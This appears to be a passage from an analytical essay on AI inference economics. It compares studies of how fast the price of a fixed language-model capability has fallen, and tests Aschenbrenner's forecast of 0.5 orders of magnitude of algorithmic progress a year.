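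Chen and colleagues ran eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks and compared the cost of every pair on each set. In 55 of 252 comparisons, or 22%, the model with the lower list price cost more to run. Running all the tasks cost $643 with Gemini 3 Flash and $527 with GPT-5.2, although Flash's list price was 78% lower. Excluding the cost of thinking tokens eliminated 70% of these reversals. A later version of the study found reversals in about a third of 336 comparisons, according to *The Price of Thinking* (2026).

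Google's own models show the same thing. Willison reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis spent $1,552 running its benchmark on Gemini 3.5 Flash and $892 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though 3.5 Flash's list price was 25% lower. The list price of 3.5 Flash was three times that of Gemini 3 Flash, but the benchmark cost 5.6 times as much to run.

The cost of a task can also vary a lot within one model, because developers can usually set how much effort the model puts in. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that higher settings cost more even on tasks the model could already solve at the lowest setting. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model cost a median of 5.3 times as much at maximum effort as at medium effort on the same task, and scored no higher.

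None of this changes the 2024 comparison much. Neither the original GPT-4 nor Gemini 1.5 Flash produced hidden thinking, and Aschenbrenner's reduction to 30x on MATH allowed for longer answers. It does matter for anyone who extends his comparison to 2026 by looking up a current price per token. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model on three hard benchmarks has risen 3x to 18x a year, even as tokens of a given quality got cheaper. In their example, if the price of inference falls 10x but a slightly better score needs 100x more inference, the record score costs 10x more than before.

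### Discounts and the cost of training

Many customers pay less than the list price. Google and OpenAI both halve it for batch jobs, where the customer agrees to wait for the results. Google also discounts cached input, which is text the model has already processed in an earlier request, to a tenth of the normal price on recent Flash models and a twentieth on Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Very long prompts can cost more per token. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a prompt of more than 200,000 tokens doubles the input price and raises the output price by half.

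Caching matters most for agents, which reread the same growing record at each step. Input made up 69% to 91% of the cost of agent work in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, and cached text made up 80% to 99% of the input in *Science Prediction Universe*. If 90% of the input is cached, Hydrogen's average input price drops from $1.50 to $0.22 per million tokens. The original GPT-4 launched without a caching discount, so list prices understate how far the price has fallen for agents.

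A price per token is also weak evidence of what the model cost to create, which for Flash includes part of the cost of training Gemini 1.5 Pro. The amount this adds to the cost per token depends on how many tokens Flash processes. Suppose Google assigned $100 million of 1.5 Pro's training cost to Flash (an invented figure). This would add $1 per million tokens, almost twice Flash's launch price, if Flash processed 100 trillion tokens in total, but only one cent per million if it processed 10 quadrillion.

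By July 2026 Google's model APIs were processing 22 billion tokens a minute, or about 12 quadrillion a year, so training costs may now add little per token, but volumes were far smaller in 2024. Google could also recover all its training costs through 1.5 Pro, which it sold for ten times as much as Flash, and leave the larger model's costs out of Flash's price. OpenAI had no comparable larger model on sale to help recover GPT-4's training costs, so part of the price gap may come from how the two companies recovered that money.

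### Google's costs and margins

Neither company publishes its margin on running each model. The closest public figure is the operating margin of Google Cloud, which sells the Gemini API along with storage, computing and business software. That margin was 17% in the third quarter of 2024, when Google cut Flash's price. Two years later, Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports operating income of $11.12 billion on revenue of $30.71 billion, a margin of 36%.

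If the margin on Flash had risen by the same amount, its price would have increased by a factor of only 1.3, but it actually increased by a factor of 23. The newer models therefore probably cost much more to run per token, unless Flash's margin in 2024 was far below the division's average. It may well have been, given the price war.

Google's cost figures roughly indicate how much of the original 71x price difference came from efficiency. At 4.6x a year, costs would fall about 6x over the 14 months between GPT-4 and Flash. That would include gains from better chips and fuller use of capacity as well as algorithms, and it is consistent with the 3x a year that Aschenbrenner attributes to algorithms. The remaining 12x would have to come from profit margins, differences between the two companies' hardware, and Flash probably being a much smaller model.

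The 6x figure is probably too low for a fixed level of ability, because Google was also improving its models. The model behind AI Overviews doubled in size during the 18 months in which its cost per query fell by 90%. If cost per query is proportional to model size, the cost at constant size fell 20x over that period, or 7.4x a year, which would be about 10x over 14 months.

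## How fast the price of a fixed capability has fallen

The blended price gap between the original GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash is equivalent to a 39x fall per year. Studies of many models have found rates from under 2x to 900x a year, depending on the test, the score held fixed and the period. The price of matching GPT-4 fell about 40x a year on science questions, but only 12x to 16x a year on MMLU, a knowledge test. Aschenbrenner's comparison was therefore typical of its time for reasoning but too steep for knowledge. Prices have mostly fallen more slowly since then.

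### Epoch AI's trend lines

Epoch AI published the best-known estimate in March 2025. It chose a score, such as GPT-4's 86% on MMLU, and selected each model that was the cheapest yet to reach that score when it was released. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those models' prices over time. A straight line here means that the price falls by the same factor every year, and the slope gives that factor.

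Epoch AI estimated how fast the price of reaching a given score fell, for many score levels on six benchmarks, with at least four models for each trend line. The price fell by 9x to 900x a year, with a median of 50x. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell by 40x a year, almost the same as the rate from the Flash comparison.

The top of the range is based on little data. The 900x figure appears to be the rate at which the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond fell, fitted to four models released within seven months. From May to September 2024 the price fell from $7.50 to $2.19, a rate of about 29x a year. Most of the slope comes from one small model, Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December at $0.12. Epoch AI found that the fastest trends all began after January 2024 and doubted that they would last. Removing earlier models raised the median rate from 50x to 200x.

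Price per token could also mislead if cheaper models need more tokens. Epoch AI left out reasoning models for this reason and checked six trends against the cost of running the tests. In the trend where the two measures differed most, cost fell 200x a year and price per token fell 400x, so the fall is still large after accounting for longer answers. The check doesn't cover the excluded reasoning models.

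### A dating problem in the price table

Epoch AI's table lists May 2024 prices of $0.13 for Flash and $2.19 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but these are the blended prices after Google's cuts of August and October. The error probably comes from the price source, Artificial Analysis. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues point out in an early analysis of the same data that it lists a model's current price, not its launch price.

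The error matters for the line at GPT-4's MMLU score because Pro is one of only five models on it. Pro launched at $5.25, ten times Flash's price. The table below gives the listed prices beside a corrected series, which includes Pro twice, at its launch price and again at the start of October.

| Model | Years after GPT-4 | Price as listed | Corrected price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4 | 0 | $37.50 | $37.50 |
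| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.65 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| GPT-4o | 1.17 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | 1.19 | $2.19 | $5.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, October 2024 | 1.55 | – | $2.19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.90 | $0.18 | $0.18 |

With *t* for the years and *y* for the base-10 logarithm of the price, the slope of the best-fitting line is

slope = Σ(*t* − mean *t*)(*y* − mean *y*) ÷ Σ(*t* − mean *t*)².

For the listed prices, this is −2.387 ÷ 1.997 = −1.195, so the price falls by a factor of 10^1.195, or 15.7, each year. For the corrected prices, it is −2.487 ÷ 2.268 = −1.097, or a factor of 12.5 each year. With Pro's price corrected to $5.25, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would also have set a new low of $3.50 in July 2024. Epoch AI's rule would then include it, which gives a factor of about 12 each year.

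The same mistake can also make a price decline look slower than it was. On GPQA Diamond, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku had already matched GPT-4's 33% in March 2024 at $0.50, two months before Flash. Flash's true launch price of $0.525 was not a new low, so Flash no longer counts toward the trend, and two open-weight models from that summer, Gemma 2 27B and Mistral NeMo, take its place. Refitting with the table's rounded prices raises the rate from 43x to about 48x, though the open-weight prices may also date from after launch. The dating problem doesn't overturn Epoch AI's broad finding, but it shows how much one or two points can change the fitted rate.

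### The AI Index's 280-fold fall

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, makes another widely quoted comparison. It reports that the price of matching GPT-3.5's MMLU score of 64.8% fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. The $0.07 model was Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller relative of Flash. Both prices are in Epoch AI's table, so the comparison isn't independent evidence.

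The chapter reports that the price fell more than 280-fold "in approximately 18 months", but the two dates are 22 months apart. That makes the rate about 22x a year, rather than the 43x a year implied by 18 months. The choice of starting point changes the rate even more. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo at $2 in March 2023, so the first tenfold drop took a little over three months. Measured from that release, the price fell about 8x a year.

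### The cost of a whole test

*The Price of Progress* avoids both the dating problem and the token problem. Gundlach and colleagues used the Internet Archive to recover price lists from April 2024 to November 2025, so each price has a date when it was on offer. They then multiplied each model's prices by the number of tokens it used on a test to get the cost of running the whole test, including any hidden thinking.

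They did this for GPQA Diamond, for a set of AIME-style mathematics problems and for SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real bugs in software. For each test they fitted the equation

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time.

The logit, ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. β₂ measures how cost changes over time at a given score. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, since a buyer would have little reason to choose the others.

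| Test | Yearly fall, best-value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x | 3.8x |
| AIME | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x | 7.0x |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32.2x | 1.6x |

Gundlach and colleagues put the overall fall in the price of a fixed capability at 5x to 10x a year. The programming estimate comes from 13 observations and is compatible with no fall.

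That average combines very different rates. The cost fell 31x a year for models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7x a year for those in the lowest. GPT-4's score of 33% is below the 40–60% band, so the slow rate probably applies to its level. Epoch AI's data suggest that the rate is slow because the steepest fall came before the archived prices begin. The price of matching GPT-4 on this test fell 75-fold in the year to March 2024, but only about fourfold in the following nine months.

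Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model rose 3x to 18x a year. Some of the benchmark progress came from this extra spending. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test constant, GPQA Diamond scores among the best-value models rose about half as fast.

### Why the two studies disagree

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for finding a slower price fall than Epoch AI: they count the tokens models use, start a year later, and have almost ten times as many models per test. The later start probably matters a lot, because the price of GPT-4-level performance collapsed early. Token counts matter mainly for reasoning models, since Epoch AI's check found at most a twofold difference for other models.

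Epoch AI's choice of score levels may add to the gap. Each of its lines starts with a model that had just set a record, and such models tend to be expensive because nobody else sells anything as good. Part of the price drop along each line therefore comes from losing that early premium. The rate fairly describes how the price fell, but it is a poor guide to gains in efficiency.

Both methods assume that models with equal scores are equally able. Gundlach and colleagues also assume that prices fall at the same rate at every score, although the rate differs between their own bands. Epoch AI's lines are better for estimating how the price of GPT-4's abilities changed between 2023 and 2024, but the later study by Gundlach and colleagues is more reliable for the rate since then.

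### Estimates from 2026

The newest estimate is much lower than either. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) combined scores from 64 benchmarks into a single capability scale and compared it with 21,024 list prices. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a given capability fell about 40% a year, or 1.7x (95% interval roughly 1.1x to 2.4x).

Zhu's figure covers all the benchmarked models on sale, including expensive ones, so it should be lower than a figure for only the cheapest models. But he also finds that the lowest prices in his data fell more slowly than the earlier studies reported. Half of the total fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered his data. He finds no fall from January to July 2026, which fits the price increases for newer Flash models.

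When he dropped six benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated price fall shrank by more than half under two of his three statistical treatments. If leaked questions raise the scores of newer models, the price of a fixed capability seems to fall faster than it does. The estimates from Epoch AI and from Gundlach and colleagues are open to the same error.

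The cost per task is less settled. Zhu could not establish that it has fallen, but he had token counts from only one date. He reports that Emberson and Roodman (2026) found it falling about 13x a year since 2023. He can't test their result because his data include only 14 of the 87 models on their frontier.

### How much of the fall comes from algorithms

To separate the effect of algorithms on price from that of profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues look at open-weight models. Any company can run these, so competition should keep the price close to the cost of serving them. They estimate that better hardware cuts costs by 30% a year, so they remove its effect by dividing the yearly price-reduction factor by 1.43 (1 ÷ 0.7).

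| | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall, all licences | 5.3x | 11.7x |
| Yearly fall, open-weight models | 4.6x | 4.7x |
| Left after removing hardware (algorithms) | 3.2x | 3.3x |
| All licences ÷ open-weight (competition) | 1.15x | 2.5x |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 70% of the price fall on GPQA Diamond but only 48% on AIME, where competition accounts for 37%. The rate for algorithms is about 3x a year on both tests, which is encouraging. But this rate is what remains after subtracting other causes, so it includes better training data, distillation and fuller use of chips, along with any fall in the profit margins of companies that serve open-weight models.

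The figure also depends on which models are included. If all open-weight models are counted, not just the best value, the hardware-adjusted GPQA Diamond figure is 0.85x, so costs rose slightly. The group's earlier analysis of open-weight prices gave 3x to 12x a year, depending on the statistical method.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) attributes 103.7% of the cost reduction to software and −0.9% to hardware. This is weak evidence against the split above, because Du's software share is also a residual and can include the effect of falling profit margins. The paper itself argues that competition made prices fall faster from May 2024.

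### The test of Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner's 0.5 OOM a year is a factor of 3.16, almost identical to the estimates of 3.2x and 3.3x. The closeness is partly luck, since the 90% interval on GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5x to 6.8x, or 0.19 to 0.83 OOM a year. Over four years that would be 0.7 to 3.3 OOMs, slightly wider than his own range of 1 to 3.

More importantly, his forecast is about training and the estimate is about inference, and the two numbers shouldn't match under the Chinchilla rule that he uses for GPT-3 and GPT-4. If training becomes *g* times more efficient each year, the same ability needs 1/*g* as much training computation, so the model and the cost of running it both shrink by a factor of √*g*. With his forecast of *g* = 3.16 (0.5 OOMs a year), inference would get only 1.8x cheaper a year. Smaller models alone would make it 3.2x cheaper only if *g* were about 10,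 or 1 OOM a year, which is twice his forecast.

In practice, developers depart from that rule, mostly in ways that make efficiency gains look larger for inference than for training. They train small models on far more data than the rule recommends, because a small model is cheap to run even if it was wasteful to train. They also store parameters at lower precision and process requests in larger batches, which can cut serving costs without making training cheaper. An inference gain of 3x a year could accompany a training gain well above or well below 3x, so it can't confirm the forecast.

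Direct estimates of training efficiency are a better test, though they are noisy. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects them. The estimate of 3x a year from the language-model study that Aschenbrenner relied on now has a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x. The article's own guess is around 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16x to 60x a year for 2023 to 2025.

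These higher figures include gains from training after the main run, some of which Aschenbrenner counts as unhobbling. They can also leave out the compute used to train the larger model from which a smaller one was distilled. The Epoch AI article describes experiments led by Hans Gundlach that gave only 2.2x a year, but that estimate relies on a long extrapolation from small models. On this evidence, 0.5 OOM a year looks more likely to be too low than too high.
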